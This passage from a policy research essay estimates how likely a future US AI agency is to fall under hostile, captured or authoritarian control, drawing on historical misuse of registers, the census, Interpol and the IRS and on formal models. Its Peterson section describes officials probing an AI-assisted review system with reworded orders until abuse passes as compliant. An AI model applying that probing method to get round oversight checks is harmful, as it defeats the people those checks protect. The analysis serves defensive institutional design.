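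The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Little and Meng call the difference between the global trends modest and agree that some countries are backsliding. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict what the experts' scores should be. They count the result as evidence of decline, but Little and Meng point out that the decline is tiny and within the margin of error, and that the trend is almost identical to their own. Kaufman (2025) agrees that the outright collapse of democracies has been far from catastrophic worldwide, but adds that counting only collapses leaves out a much larger number of less severe declines.

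If half of the democracies that V-Dem recorded as declining since 1994 did not really decline, then 77% went thirty years without a decline, not 54%. The ten-year chance of a decline would fall from 19% to 8%, and the chance of a decline that ends in breakdown from 16% to 7%. This assumption is probably too generous to the sceptics, because V-Dem is less likely to record a coup by mistake than a slight loss of press freedom. The choice of comparison group matters much more, since the rate for democracies already in decline is above 50%.

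Little and Meng's evidence is most useful for authoritarian successors, because such governments avoid losing elections and leaving office. It is less useful for judging what a government does with its agencies before it leaves. Expert ratings of courts, legislatures and civil liberties are better evidence of that, and those are the parts of the American score that fell in 2025.

### Captured agencies

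Capture is hard to measure because a decision that helps a company may also be good policy. Economists therefore compare decisions that should be alike. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them.

Lenient decisions can have other causes, though. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining. Federal supervisors downgraded the banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers found no sign that state supervisors were hoping for jobs in banking, and linked the gap partly to concern for local economies. The prospect of a private job can even make officials tougher. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and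 colleagues (2015) followed trial lawyers at the US securities regulator on cases from 1990 to 2007. The results mostly fit the idea that lawyers pursue cases aggressively to show future employers their skill.

Such studies can detect a bias in one kind of decision. They don't show what share of agencies reliably do what the industry wants, so they provide no base rate to convert into a ten-year probability. But they suggest that capture is often partial. A planner could count partial capture as a reduction in the institution's benefit, for example by assuming that a licensing office is somewhat too lenient with large developers. The probability of a captured agency would then cover only the extreme case, in which the firms control the office.

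That extreme case is plausible for AI. A few companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models, and the government's testing center needs those companies' cooperation to see unreleased systems. But the companies are also rivals, so each has a reason to expose an office that favors another. It seems reasonable to estimate that an adverse controller would run the institution for 5% to 25% of its first ten years, but this is a judgment based on little data.

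### Why past rates may mislead for AI

Most of the agencies in these records were not worth fighting over. Few presidents have cared who runs the patent office. An office that decides who may release the most capable AI systems would attract companies that want to shut out competitors and leaders who want to stay in power. Such a leader might ignore other agencies but personally choose the head of this one. An adverse controller is therefore more likely at the AI office than at an average agency under the same government.

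AI may also make democracies recover less often. According to the V-Dem Institute brief, most recent recoveries were due to courts, elections, broad opposition coalitions and mass protest. If a government can use AI to watch its opponents and replace officials who might refuse orders, protest and refusal will achieve less than they did in the past. No country has yet tested this, but the historical recovery rate is better treated as an upper limit.

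The risk from hostile administrations could rise or fall as AI becomes more powerful. Fewer presidents will want to starve the institutions that oversee AI, as the Trump administration's change of course in 2026 suggests, but more may want to redirect them. The share of years under a hostile administration might stay the same while the harm done in each year grows.

Nobody can measure the size of these effects yet. One simple test is to double the odds of an adverse controller, which turns a 16% chance into 28%, and see whether the decision changes. The historical rates need less correction for an institution with little power to abuse, such as a disclosure law.

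### A range for each kind

These ranges are for a US federal AI institution founded in 2027:

| Controller | Chance of at least one in ten years | Share of the ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile administration | 20–60% | 10–30% |
| Captured agency | No usable rate | 5–25% |
| Authoritarian successor | 5–35% | 3–18% |

The lower figure for an authoritarian successor is below the political scientists' 8% because their past forecasts were too pessimistic. The upper figure is their 35% on the loose reading. The share of years is about half the chance of a takeover, assuming a takeover is equally likely at any time and lasts for the rest of the decade. Someone who thinks the United States will follow the usual path of declining democracies would choose a figure above 50%. For an average democracy, V-Dem's record supports about 7% to 16% over ten years.

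The low ends of the three shares add up to 18%, well above the 10% in the licensing example. But more than half of the 18% comes from hostile administrations, many of which would only neglect the office.

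## What later rulers have done with inherited institutions

The harm an adverse controller would do is harder to estimate than the likelihood of having one, because nobody keeps count of such harm. The best evidence comes from older institutions that later rulers turned to new ends. Four cases are well documented: the Dutch population register under German occupation, the US census in the Second World War, Interpol's wanted notices, and the US tax service under President Nixon. To work out the marginal misuse in each, a planner needs to know what the institution was for, who came to direct it, what they did with it, and what they could have done without it.

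### The Dutch population register

Before the Second World War, the Dutch state kept records on nearly all its residents. *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (Methorst and Lentz, 1936), written by the two civil servants in charge, describes a system of family and individual cards used for ordinary administration.

Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, and Hitler put Arthur Seyss-Inquart, an Austrian Nazi, in charge. In January 1941 Seyss-Inquart ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 160,820 people registered and that hardly anyone seems to have refused. Officials copied the answers onto the cards in the population register and made a separate catalogue of Jews for the German office that selected people for deportation.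 The German security police did not want to wait months for the catalogue, so they had Dutch municipalities draw up lists as well. From April 1941 everyone aged 15 or over needed an identity card. According to the Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*, Lentz designed the card, and Jews' cards later carried a large J.

The deportations began in July 1942. Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, an essay for the Anne Frank House, compare the outcome with that in Belgium and France:

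| Country | Jewish population | Share who died | Share of deported Jews whom the country's own police arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 74% | 1 in 4 |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 38% | 1 in 6 |
| France | 320,000 | 25% | 2 in 3 |

The historian Johan Blom, whose work Croes reviews, mainly blamed the thoroughness of the Dutch bureaucracy, which kept nearly complete records and issued identity cards that were hard to forge. At Belgium's death rate, about 53,000 Dutch Jews would have died instead of 104,000. The register can hardly explain the whole difference of 51,000, because the countries differed in many other ways. But if it explained even a tenth, it accounted for about 5,000 deaths.

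Griffioen and Zeller mostly blame other factors. The German police had almost complete control of deportations in the Netherlands, less in Belgium and none in France, where the Vichy government stopped making large-scale arrests in October 1942. In the Netherlands the police also deceived people by issuing tens of thousands of provisional exemptions, which kept people from going into hiding, and then cancelling the exemptions one by one. Organised help for people in hiding came only after most of the deportations.

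Croes objects to explanations that treat the Netherlands as a whole. Officials registered Jews in the same way everywhere, yet 12% survived in Winschoten and 64% in Tilburg. Croes concludes that registration alone did not doom anyone and at most made persecution easier. In *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, Tammes tested the idea more widely, across 21 countries or areas occupied by the Nazis or allied with them and across all Dutch municipalities. He found that registration alone had no significant effect on the share of Jews who died.

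These results refute the claim that the register made the killing possible, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. Because the register was the same in every town, it can't explain why survival differed between towns, but it could still have lowered survival in all of them. The comparison between countries avoids that problem, though with only 21 cases it could easily miss a moderate effect. Registration may also have mattered mainly where the police were eager to use it. Croes found lower survival in towns where more of the local policemen were pro-German, but a pro-German mayor made no significant difference.

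The occupiers could have made lists without the old register, since they ordered a registration of their own. They also killed on a far larger scale without such records. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* points out that most Jews in occupied Europe lived in the east, where the Germans would not have found even the machines for tabulating a census. The old register may still have helped, because anyone who ignored the 1941 order had to worry that officials would compare the two sets of records. The occupiers also inherited Lentz, who set up the registration of Jews for them, and an experienced staff may have been more useful to them than the old register's cards.

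Even the identity card was less secure than its reputation suggested. The National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries* describes how Alice Cohn, a Jewish refugee from Germany, altered blank cards and photographs for the resistance and saved hundreds of people.

The register most likely added a small share of an enormous harm. Even a small share may be enough for the misuse discount to matter. Accurate population records are useful, but it would take a great deal of administrative convenience to make up for several thousand deaths.

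### The American census in wartime

The US Census Bureau carried out the 1940 census under a promise of confidentiality, which the government later broke. Nobody had taken over the bureau in between, and Franklin Roosevelt was president both times.

The law barred the Census Bureau from revealing data that could identify a person, but in March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the bureau share census data with other agencies for use in the war. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the bureau had helped lobby for the change. Most of what we know about the results comes from the researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson.

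One of the two kinds of information the bureau gave out was a count of Japanese Americans by neighborhood, without names. In LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*, former bureau director Kenneth Prewitt explains that the authorities learned from such counts which blocks to search. Snopes describes the counts as a way to speed up the removal of Japanese Americans from their homes.

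The Census Bureau also disclosed names and addresses. In August 1943 the Treasury secretary asked for a list of everyone of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C., because the Secret Service was investigating reported threats against Roosevelt. The man who had talked of killing the president was already in a mental hospital. According to Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, the government had the list within seven days, and the bureau also gave the FBI information on other people. The researchers found that the bureau broke no law, because the 1942 act allowed the disclosures. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* notes that the bureau nevertheless denied for decades that it had handed over names.

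The army could have removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast without the census. It posted orders telling everyone of Japanese ancestry in a district to report, and most people obeyed. The census block counts mainly saved time. The people on the Washington list lived far from the area of mass removal, and the list probably did them little harm beyond the fear and suspicion it brought.

The case matters more as evidence about legal protection. The confidentiality rule applied in peacetime, when nobody powerful wanted the data, and Congress suspended it within four months of Pearl Harbor. A planner who considered only changes of party would also have missed the danger, because the same president went from faithful to adverse during the war. But the 1942 provision expired in 1947, so nobody had to persuade a later president to give up the power.

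### Interpol's wanted notices

Interpol connects the police of 196 countries. Each government runs a national bureau, which can use a red notice to ask all the others to find and provisionally arrest someone. Interpol's constitution forbids political, military, religious or racial activity, and its notices have helped police catch war criminals and drug traffickers. A government can misuse the system through its own bureau, without taking over the headquarters in Lyon. With 196 members, at least one almost certainly has an adverse controller at any given time.

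Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*, which draws on thousands of leaked files, puts the number of red notices at 86,000, of which the public can see fewer than 10%. In September 2024 Russia had the most, with 4,817, followed by Peru with 4,457 and Tajikistan with 3,493, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026). A country may have a high count because it has many fugitives, so the results of complaints are better evidence of abuse. In 2024 Interpol's complaints commission reviewed 194 files linked to Russia, and close to half broke the organisation's rules. Most people complain only if they think they have a case, so the share among all Russian notices is probably lower.

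Other counts vary widely. An Interpol unit found 2,462 improper notices and similar requests in 2024. Freedom House, which could count only the cases that came to light, documented 11 politically motivated uses of Interpol in 2025, according to Peters & Peters' *INTERPOL abuse identified in latest Freedom House report* (2026).

The harm to each person can be severe. Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol* describes Eugene Lavrenchuk, a former head of a Moscow theatre who had called Putin a criminal. Italian police arrested him on a Russian fraud charge, and he spent a month in prison and two months under house arrest. Interpol eventually judged the case political and deleted his name. Democracies can misuse the system too. Interpol took 13 years to delete a notice that Japan had obtained against Paul Watson, an anti-whaling activist, and Watson spent five months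 of that time in prison in Greenland.

Without Interpol, Russia could still have brought the same charge and asked Italy directly for help, but it would have had to know where Lavrenchuk was going or write to every country he might visit. Governments can also threaten exiles without Interpol. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, describes a businessman who got a call warning that China would destroy him if he didn't come home. But a phone call can't get someone imprisoned in Italy, so Interpol probably adds most of this harm.

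Interpol can restrict a member that abuses the system by checking its requests more closely or suspending its access. *Corrective Measures and the Problem of Transparency at INTERPOL* (Magri, Bromund and Grossman, 2026) reports that 30% to 40% of one country's notices broke the rules over six months, and that many of these targeted activists and critics. Under supervision, the rate fell to zero within two years. Interpol told the British parliament about a similar success, and says such measures are meant to guide countries, not to punish them. Magri and colleagues, who work as lawyers or expert witnesses, object that Interpol misses the chance to deter other countries because it usually keeps the names of restricted members secret.

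A fall in improper notices may also exaggerate the fall in misuse, because Interpol checked its stolen-vehicle database less closely than its notices. While under closer supervision, Belarus reported the car of Veronika Tsepkalo, an opposition figure, as stolen, and police arrested her at the border between Albania and Greece in August 2024. Interpol later removed 83 vehicles that Belarus had listed in the database.

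### Nixon and the tax service

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit anyone and see their finances in order to collect taxes. Nixon wanted it to go after his enemies, and he told his aides that the next commissioner must be "a ruthless son of a bitch" who would do as he was told.

President Nixon went through three IRS commissioners without finding a compliant one. He fired Randolph Thrower in 1971 after disputes over political audits. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the next commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Time's *More Evidence* adds that both men kept refusing under heavy pressure from Dean, although the White House got its way on some other requests. The third commissioner, Donald Alexander, announced that if the president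 wanted favours, "they have appointed the wrong man".

Feinsilber (1973), in *Investigation Indicates IRS Resisted Political Pressure*, reported that congressional investigators later found that the 575 people on the list had faced about twice as many audits as other people with similar incomes. The investigators found no political motive and attributed the difference to the large deductions such people tend to claim. That explanation is plausible for a list full of film stars and rich donors, but it doesn't rule out a few political audits. The investigators were less confident that the IRS had resisted requests to treat Nixon's friends leniently.

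The structure of the IRS made these refusals somewhat easier. Tax Notes' *Nixon Aide Tried to Weaponize the IRS by Pressuring the Commissioner* (2023) explains that a 1952 reform had left the commissioner as the agency's only political appointee. Dean complained in a memo that the White House could not place its supporters in the agency, get information on its enemies or start audits. The reform also moved control of investigations to local offices, 58 of them by the 1970s, so an order from Washington had to pass through many people who chose their own cases.

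But the same agency had given in to pressure from Congress and the White House in 1969 and set up a secret unit in Washington, the Special Service Staff. The Senate Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes the unit. It worked from lists of activists, some of which came from the FBI, and reviewed the taxes of 8,000 people and 3,000 groups, including the Ford Foundation and fifty branches of the National Urban League. The unit bypassed the local offices, partly because they would probably have resisted. Alexander learned of it only after he took over in 1973, and he abolished it.

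The tax service also let the FBI and CIA see almost any return without giving a reason. The FBI used returns to provoke audits of people it was trying to disrupt. Political use of the tax service began before Nixon. In 1961, after President Kennedy criticised right-wing groups, the tax service began a test audit of them. This grew into a plan to investigate 10,000 tax-exempt organisations.

Nixon could have harassed his opponents through the FBI, but the FBI relied on tax returns, so the tax service's records were hard to replace. Luck also played a large part in his failure with the 575. The attorney general had recommended Walters as someone who would cooperate, and was wrong. After the 1972 election Nixon planned to remove officials left over from earlier administrations, but according to Tax Notes, Congress was investigating his use of the tax service within months of Alexander's appointment.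 A president who was better at picking loyalists, or who had no scandal, might have succeeded.

### What famous cases leave out

Historians study these institutions largely because something went wrong with them, or nearly did. Registers that pass quietly from one government to the next get less attention, so a planner who averaged over the famous cases would overestimate both the chance of misuse and the usual harm. The disclosures described here come from one of the 24 censuses the United States has held since 1790. In April 2025 Interpol had six of its 196 members under special measures, about 3%. That figure probably understates misuse, because Turkey was not among the six although an internal memo said its requests broke the rules more often than most.

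Officials also hide abuse, which creates a bias in the other direction. The Special Service Staff operated for four years before the new commissioner found out about it. Refusals leave even less evidence. Walters locked Dean's list in his safe, and the public might never have heard of it if Watergate had not brought investigators to the agency.

Researchers can avoid much of this bias by choosing cases before looking at the results. Tammes came closest, by comparing places under Nazi influence whether or not they were known for their registers. Tammes found no significant effect, whereas the Dutch case alone would suggest a large one. The famous cases are therefore most useful for learning how misuse works and how bad it can get, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

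The Dutch case also involves a foreign army, whereas the earlier estimates of an adverse controller cover hostile administrations, captured agencies and domestic authoritarians. A planner who uses the Dutch death toll for H should therefore make some adjustment before combining it with those probabilities.

### Which powers did the harm

Lists of people did harm in all four cases. They are easy to copy, and a new user doesn't need the cooperation of whoever made them. Once the Secret Service had its names, the Census Bureau could not take them back. But an inherited list added the most harm when the ruler could not easily make another. As a rough guess from these few cases, an inherited list might add a tenth or less of the harm if the ruler could order a new one within months. It might add much more if it contains information people would not reveal again, such as their finances.

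Cross-border enforcement is the inherited institution that most clearly adds to a ruler's power. A dictator already controls the police at home, so another domestic power changes little, but Interpol gives the dictator use of the police in countries that would not knowingly help.

Secrecy mostly prolonged misuse. Lavrenchuk could contest the Russian request only after his arrest, and the groups that the Special Service Staff reviewed could not object to a unit they had never heard of. Secrecy also hides how misuse is remedied, so countries that misuse Interpol rarely see another country publicly named for it.

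There is less evidence on discretion, an official's freedom to grant or refuse something case by case. The Dutch exemptions are the most disturbing example, because people who hoped for a favour from the authorities were less likely to flee. Croes doubts that the exemptions mattered much outside Amsterdam. More than 93% of the Jewish Council staff and relatives who were still exempt in April 1943 lived in that city. None of the four cases is a good test of the power to block a product or a business. The actions against Anthropic in 2026 are a closer test.

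The powers that did the least harm required many officials to act on a named target and give a reason. Dean could not get his audits because they had to go through a commissioner and then through local offices with their own criteria. When the White House got what it wanted from the tax service, it usually went around that process. This protection depends on who the lower-level officials are. In Dutch towns, the share of pro-German policemen mattered, but the mayor's loyalties did not. A controller who can replace lower-level officials therefore removes most of the obstacle.

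### AI tools that democracies already use

Some AI systems in use today have the same features. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined six of them and looked for whatever would make authoritarian practices easier:

| System | Where | What it does | One feature that enables abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read licence plates | Police give vague reasons for their searches |
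| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public | Operators decide what use is proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagged possible welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommends people as military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on a check |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines police surveillance data | Draws on medical, utility and location records |
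| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro fares by facial recognition | The law exempts security agencies from its limits |

The researchers used public documents, audits and investigative reporting to follow each system through ten stages, from the original idea and the purchase to testing, oversight and current use. They found no clear pattern in how the enabling features differed between democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences. Merged databases, gaps in regulation and safeguards that users could ignore appeared under both.

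This is less surprising than it sounds, because the study included only systems for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information. It also left the features that restrain abuse for later work, so a British van and a Chinese police platform may look more alike than they are. The study compared different countries over the same period, and none of the six systems passed from a democratic government to an authoritarian one, so it gives no rate of misuse after a handover.

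Existing surveillance systems suggest what a later controller would inherit. Moscow introduced Sfera to make paying fares easier, and by 2022 police had detained 141 residents it identified for taking part in protests. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities. Their ownership is scattered, so no president could simply order the whole network to do something. But this has also let federal agencies get data through informal deals with local users, despite state laws against sharing it. An adverse administration could make more of those deals without building anything.

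Only SlimmeCheck formally ended. Amsterdam had tested it for bias and published results showing that it did worse than the existing method, and city officials cited those results when they shut it down. Sania and colleagues advise developers to assume that someone will repurpose a government system and to build limits into the technology itself. The older cases support this advice. Congress needed only one new law to open the census records, but it could not have released information that the census had never collected.

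## What formal models say about institutions a rival may inherit

A government that worries about its successor can decide to build less. Economists and political scientists have modelled that decision mathematically, mostly for tax systems and government agencies. In the older models, the builders fear that a rival party or interest group will inherit what they create. A 2026 model of governments that use AI replaces the rival with a possible autocrat.

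### Why rulers leave the state weak

Besley and Persson (2009), in *The origins of state capacity*, ask why many governments never build a good tax service or good courts. Their model has two groups of citizens and two periods. In the first period, the group in power sets taxes, spends the money, and decides how much to invest in the state's capacity to tax and to enforce contracts. Chance then determines which group rules next and how badly the country needs public goods such as defence. In the second period, the ruling group uses whatever capacity it has inherited. If the country badly needs defence, the rulers tax everyone and spend the money on defence. Otherwise they tax the other group as heavily as the tax service allows and give the money to their own.

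For the group that rules first, an extra unit of future tax revenue is worth:

value of future revenue = P × V + (1 − P) × (k − w) × g

P is the chance that defence will be worth paying for, and V is the value of a unit of revenue in that case. The ruling group's chance of keeping power is k, w is roughly its share of taxable wealth, and g is how much more a ruler cares about its own group than about the other. Constitutional protection for the losing side makes g smaller.

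Suppose the two groups are equally rich, and take the invented values P = 20%, V = 2 and g = 1. Future revenue is worth 0.64 to the ruling group if it has an 80% chance of keeping power, but only 0.16 if the chance is 20%. If the chance is 20% and the country will never need defence, the value is −0.3. The group then won't invest in the tax service at all, because doing so would mostly help its rivals to tax it.

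So investment falls as turnover becomes more likely, but it falls less where the losers have protection. Halving g in the example raises the value at a 20% chance of keeping power from 0.16 to 0.28. A shared need such as defence also supports investment, because the next ruler will spend the money on something both groups want. In the model, a group confident of staying in power may also invest too much, building a larger tax service than the country needs because it expects to collect the taxes itself.

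The evidence is thin. Besley and Persson point to England, where taxes rose from 16% to 20% of GDP between 1715 and 1759, while the Whigs dominated Parliament. But Britain also fought several wars then, so defence could explain the rise just as well. Across countries, a history of war and of parliamentary democracy tends to go with larger income taxes and better protection of property. Besley and Persson don't claim that one causes the other, and some of the correlations with war weaken when they compare countries within the same region. They knew of no systematic test of the claim that matters most here, that instability does the most damage where losers have little protection.

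*Weak states and steady states* (Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson, 2013) extends the model over many periods. If institutions protect the losers, the state grows and spends its money on public goods. If they don't, but the group in power expects to stay there, the state still grows but spends the money on that group. In the model, the state stays weak permanently when protection is poor and turnover is frequent.

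### Tying an agency down

The political scientist Terry Moe argued around 1990 that American interest groups do build agencies they may lose control of, but deliberately design them badly. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) sets out the argument. A group that briefly controls the government gets a rare chance to create an agency, and knows that its opponents may run it later. The group therefore writes detailed instructions into the law, adds slow procedures, limits political oversight and gives the courts a larger role. These measures insulate the agency in a broader sense than protecting its officials from dismissal. They also constrain the group's own appointees, so the agency does its job worse from the start.

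The tactic works in the United States because laws are hard to pass and therefore hard to repeal. In a parliamentary system, the next majority can simply change the law. Opponents may also get a say in the design. In Moe's example, labour had to make concessions to business that crippled the Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

De Figueiredo objects that Moe's main examples, environmentalists and consumer groups, had rarely held power and could not expect to hold it for long. De Figueiredo turns the argument into two games to find out what stronger groups would do.

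In one game, chance picks which of two groups holds power each turn. That group puts its own programme in place and decides whether to scrap the other's. A group gets 1 for a turn in which only its programme runs, 0 if only the rival's runs, and something in between if both do. The groups can agree to leave each other's programmes alone, on the understanding that if either breaks the deal, the other will retaliate at every opportunity from then on. The deal holds only if running both programmes pays each group at least:

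minimum shared payoff = 1 − d × (the weaker group's chance of winning)

Here d is how much a group values the next turn compared with this one. If d is 0.9 and the groups are evenly matched, the minimum is 0.55. If one group wins 80% of the time, the minimum rises to 0.82, because the stronger group has little to fear from retaliation. Moe expected uncertainty about the next election to encourage sabotage, but in this game restraint is easiest when the election is most uncertain.

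In the other game, a group that takes power for the first time can make its programme permanent by giving up some of its effectiveness. Suppose d is still 0.9, the payoff from running both programmes is 0.6, and the rival leaves its own programme unprotected. A group with a 20% chance of winning each turn should then protect its programme even if this reduces its effectiveness by up to 61%. A group with an 80% chance should accept a loss of no more than about 12%. It is therefore mostly weak groups that restrict their agencies. De Figueiredo adds that this can make weak groups look like poor administrators, which perhaps keeps them weak.

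De Figueiredo illustrates the strong case with American radio. In the 1920s almost everyone with an interest in radio wanted regulation, and the broadcasters expected no organised opposition. Congress gave the new Federal Radio Commission wide freedom to license stations in the "public interest", and in 1934 it gave the same freedom to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The broadcasters had not allowed for a controller who would turn on them, as the FCC's chairman did in 2025.

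Tariffs illustrate the case of a party that seldom wins power. Between 1871 and 1931, Republicans controlled both houses of Congress eighteen times and Democrats only five. Tariffs mostly rose under Republicans and fell under Democrats. When the Democrats returned to power in the 1930s, they moved control of tariffs from Congress to the president to make their cuts last.

Both stories fit the theory, but de Figueiredo chose them as illustrations. A proper test would need good measures of electoral uncertainty and insulation, but political scientists disagree about how to measure either, according to *Strategic Delegation?*, an experiment with US state legislators.

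### How everyone can end up with too little

These models imply that rational governments can build less capacity than everyone would like. Suppose an AI testing institute would be worth 4 units to each of two parties, whoever runs it. The party in charge can also use it to favor friendly companies, which shifts 10 units from the other party's supporters to its own. If the party now in government expects to control the institute only a quarter of the time, its expected gain is 4 + 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10, or −1. It therefore does not build the institute, and the country forgoes 8 units of shared benefit.

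The discount formula would have favored building it, because a shift between two groups of citizens leaves the country no worse off overall. In practice there would be some loss if the favored companies made worse products. A party's private discount can therefore be much larger than the public one. If a party opposes a new institution because the other side might run it, that is weak evidence that the institution would do harm on balance.

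The groups Moe describes would build the institute and write its test methods into law. That might protect the institute from a hostile administration, but the methods would soon be out of date because AI developers change their models much faster than Congress changes laws.

The models also suggest that the danger of an AI catastrophe could give rival parties a common reason to build an institution, as war does in Besley and Persson's model, if both took the danger seriously. Better protection for companies and critics on the losing side would help too. De Figueiredo's bargain is less reliable, because it works only while each side expects the other to return to power. If a government could use the institution to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 95%, the minimum shared payoff in the example would rise from 0.55 to about 0.96, and almost no deal would hold.

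### Peterson's model of rules that a successor can learn

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) considers governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. A language model's output is uncertain, so officials add fixed cut-offs, standard reasons and logs, which turn each output into a pass or a flag for further review. These rules make the system accountable, but they also let a later government learn exactly what separates a pass from a flag.

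Peterson gives the example of a ruler who wants to use a regulatory agency against opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, the ruler has to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively, and any of them might refuse or talk to the press. If the agency relies on automated review, the ruler's staff can submit an order, see whether the system flags it, and reword it until it passes.

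The model has three stages. Safeguards come first, because they depend on laws and staffing that change slowly. Next, under pressure to cut costs and delays, the builders choose the system's scale and codification. Scale is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, and codification is how standardised and repeatable that review is. Finally, a successor takes office, who is autocratic with probability δ and democratic otherwise. The builders choose the design with the highest value of:

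administrative value − costs − δ × loss from democratic failure × chance that an autocrat succeeds

Democratic failure means that courts and other overseers can no longer reliably stop or reverse what the executive does, even if elections continue. An autocrat can bring it about by openly breaking the law, which codification makes harder because records expose the violation. Or the autocrat can stay within the rules and take actions that each look defensible. The chance of success within the rules is:

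1 − exp(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + η × scale × codification

μ is the expected number of harmful moves that pass review and last long enough to matter. If there are many attempts and each has a small chance, the probability that none succeeds is about exp(−μ). μ₀ covers abuse that doesn't need the standardised system. η depends on how many versions the ruler's staff can try, how easily they can apply what they learn from review to real decisions, and how long a harmful action survives before someone reverses it. Scale multiplies codification because a larger system offers more places to try a trick, and a more standardised one makes the trick more likely to work again.

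Peterson doesn't estimate these quantities. With invented values of 0.05 for μ₀ and 1 for η, the formula gives:

| Scale | Codification | μ | Chance of success within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 58% |

Safeguards that halved η, for example by limiting how many drafts political appointees can submit, would reduce the 58% to 37%.

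### The threshold

Once a planner chooses the highest tolerable chance of abuse, the formula sets a limit on scale times codification. For a 50% chance, the limit in this example is about 0.64, so an agency with codification of 0.9 could send up to 71% of its decisions through the system.

Peterson shows how pressure to modernise can push a government past its limit even if no safeguard gets weaker. As the system handles more cases, staff can no longer check every borderline one by hand. They have to narrow what counts as borderline, so codification rises with scale.

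The basic formula is smooth, with no jump at the threshold, although Peterson writes that the risk rises sharply. If scale and codification both rise from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of success rises from 26% to 42% to 58%. Crossing the threshold is also not always a mistake. The builders in the model already account for the expected loss from democratic failure, so those who cross the threshold have judged that the benefits outweigh that loss. They go wrong if they underestimate the loss, perhaps because they expect their own party to enjoy the advantages. Peterson thinks this becomes more likely when politics is polarised.

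### When more codification becomes risky

Codification makes open abuse harder but abuse within the rules easier. Peterson assumes that each further step of codification does less to hinder open abuse, because early record-keeping exposes the most blatant violations and later rounds mostly add paperwork. Under that assumption, the total risk of abuse can switch from falling to rising at most once as codification increases.

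To illustrate this, suppose an autocrat's chance of succeeding by open abuse is 50% without codification and shrinks in proportion to exp(−3 × codification), a form Peterson also uses. With the same μ₀ and η as before, the total chance that an autocrat succeeds by either route is:

| Codification | Scale of 0.3 | Scale of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 52% |
| 0.26 | 32% | 42% |
| 0.57 | 27% | 48% |
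| 0.9 | 30% | 59% |

The safest level of codification is about 0.57 for the smaller system and 0.26 for the larger one. But a large system may need more codification than that to run, in which case it starts above its safest level.

These totals include what an autocrat could do anyway. With no AI system and no codification, the chance is also 52%, so the large and highly codified system adds only about 7 percentage points. The smaller system at its safest level lowers the risk by about 25 points, which makes its marginal misuse negative. If officials could keep equally good records without AI, though, that reduction is due to the records rather than the AI system.

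Peterson then splits codification into two parts. In the model, records that help outsiders detect and challenge abuse always lower the risk, while stable criteria that insiders can learn always raise it. The switch appears only because reforms usually bring both. A government could therefore keep the logs, restrict who may test drafts against the review system, and separate reviewers from the people who carry out decisions.

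This seems to conflict with the earlier point that a precisely worded law leaves a despot less room for misuse. Peterson accepts that codification can shrink the grey area between clearly legal and clearly illegal actions, and that the added risk disappears if the area shrinks fast enough. The risk therefore depends largely on what officials codify. A published cut-off score on a bioweapons test leaves little to argue about, but a standard checklist for deciding whether an action serves "the public interest" leaves the grey area as large as before, and insiders can learn from it which wording will pass.

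### Repairs that stop too early

Suppose a crisis pushes a government over the limit, and a democratic government later inherits the system in calmer times. It keeps the system's scale and records, and decides how much of the insiders' standardisation (codification) to undo. Larger systems are harder to take apart, and each further step costs at least as much as the last. Peterson proves that if the first step is worth its cost, and the step that reaches the limit costs more than any benefit still to be gained, the government will undo some of the codification but stop before it is back under the limit. In the example where scale and codification are both 0.9, the government would have to lower codification to 0.71 to reduce the risk to 50%. It might stop at 0.8, where the risk is still 54%.

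The result depends on repairs requiring substantial resources. The formula also implies that the political value of repair rises as the work goes on, although Peterson writes that it falls. Lowering codification from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the chance of abuse within the rules by 4 percentage points, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces it by 7.5. Early repairs achieve less because an autocrat who has many ways to succeed loses little when one is removed. A government that judged the repairs by their first results might therefore give up too soon.

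### Whether the benefits survive a bad successor

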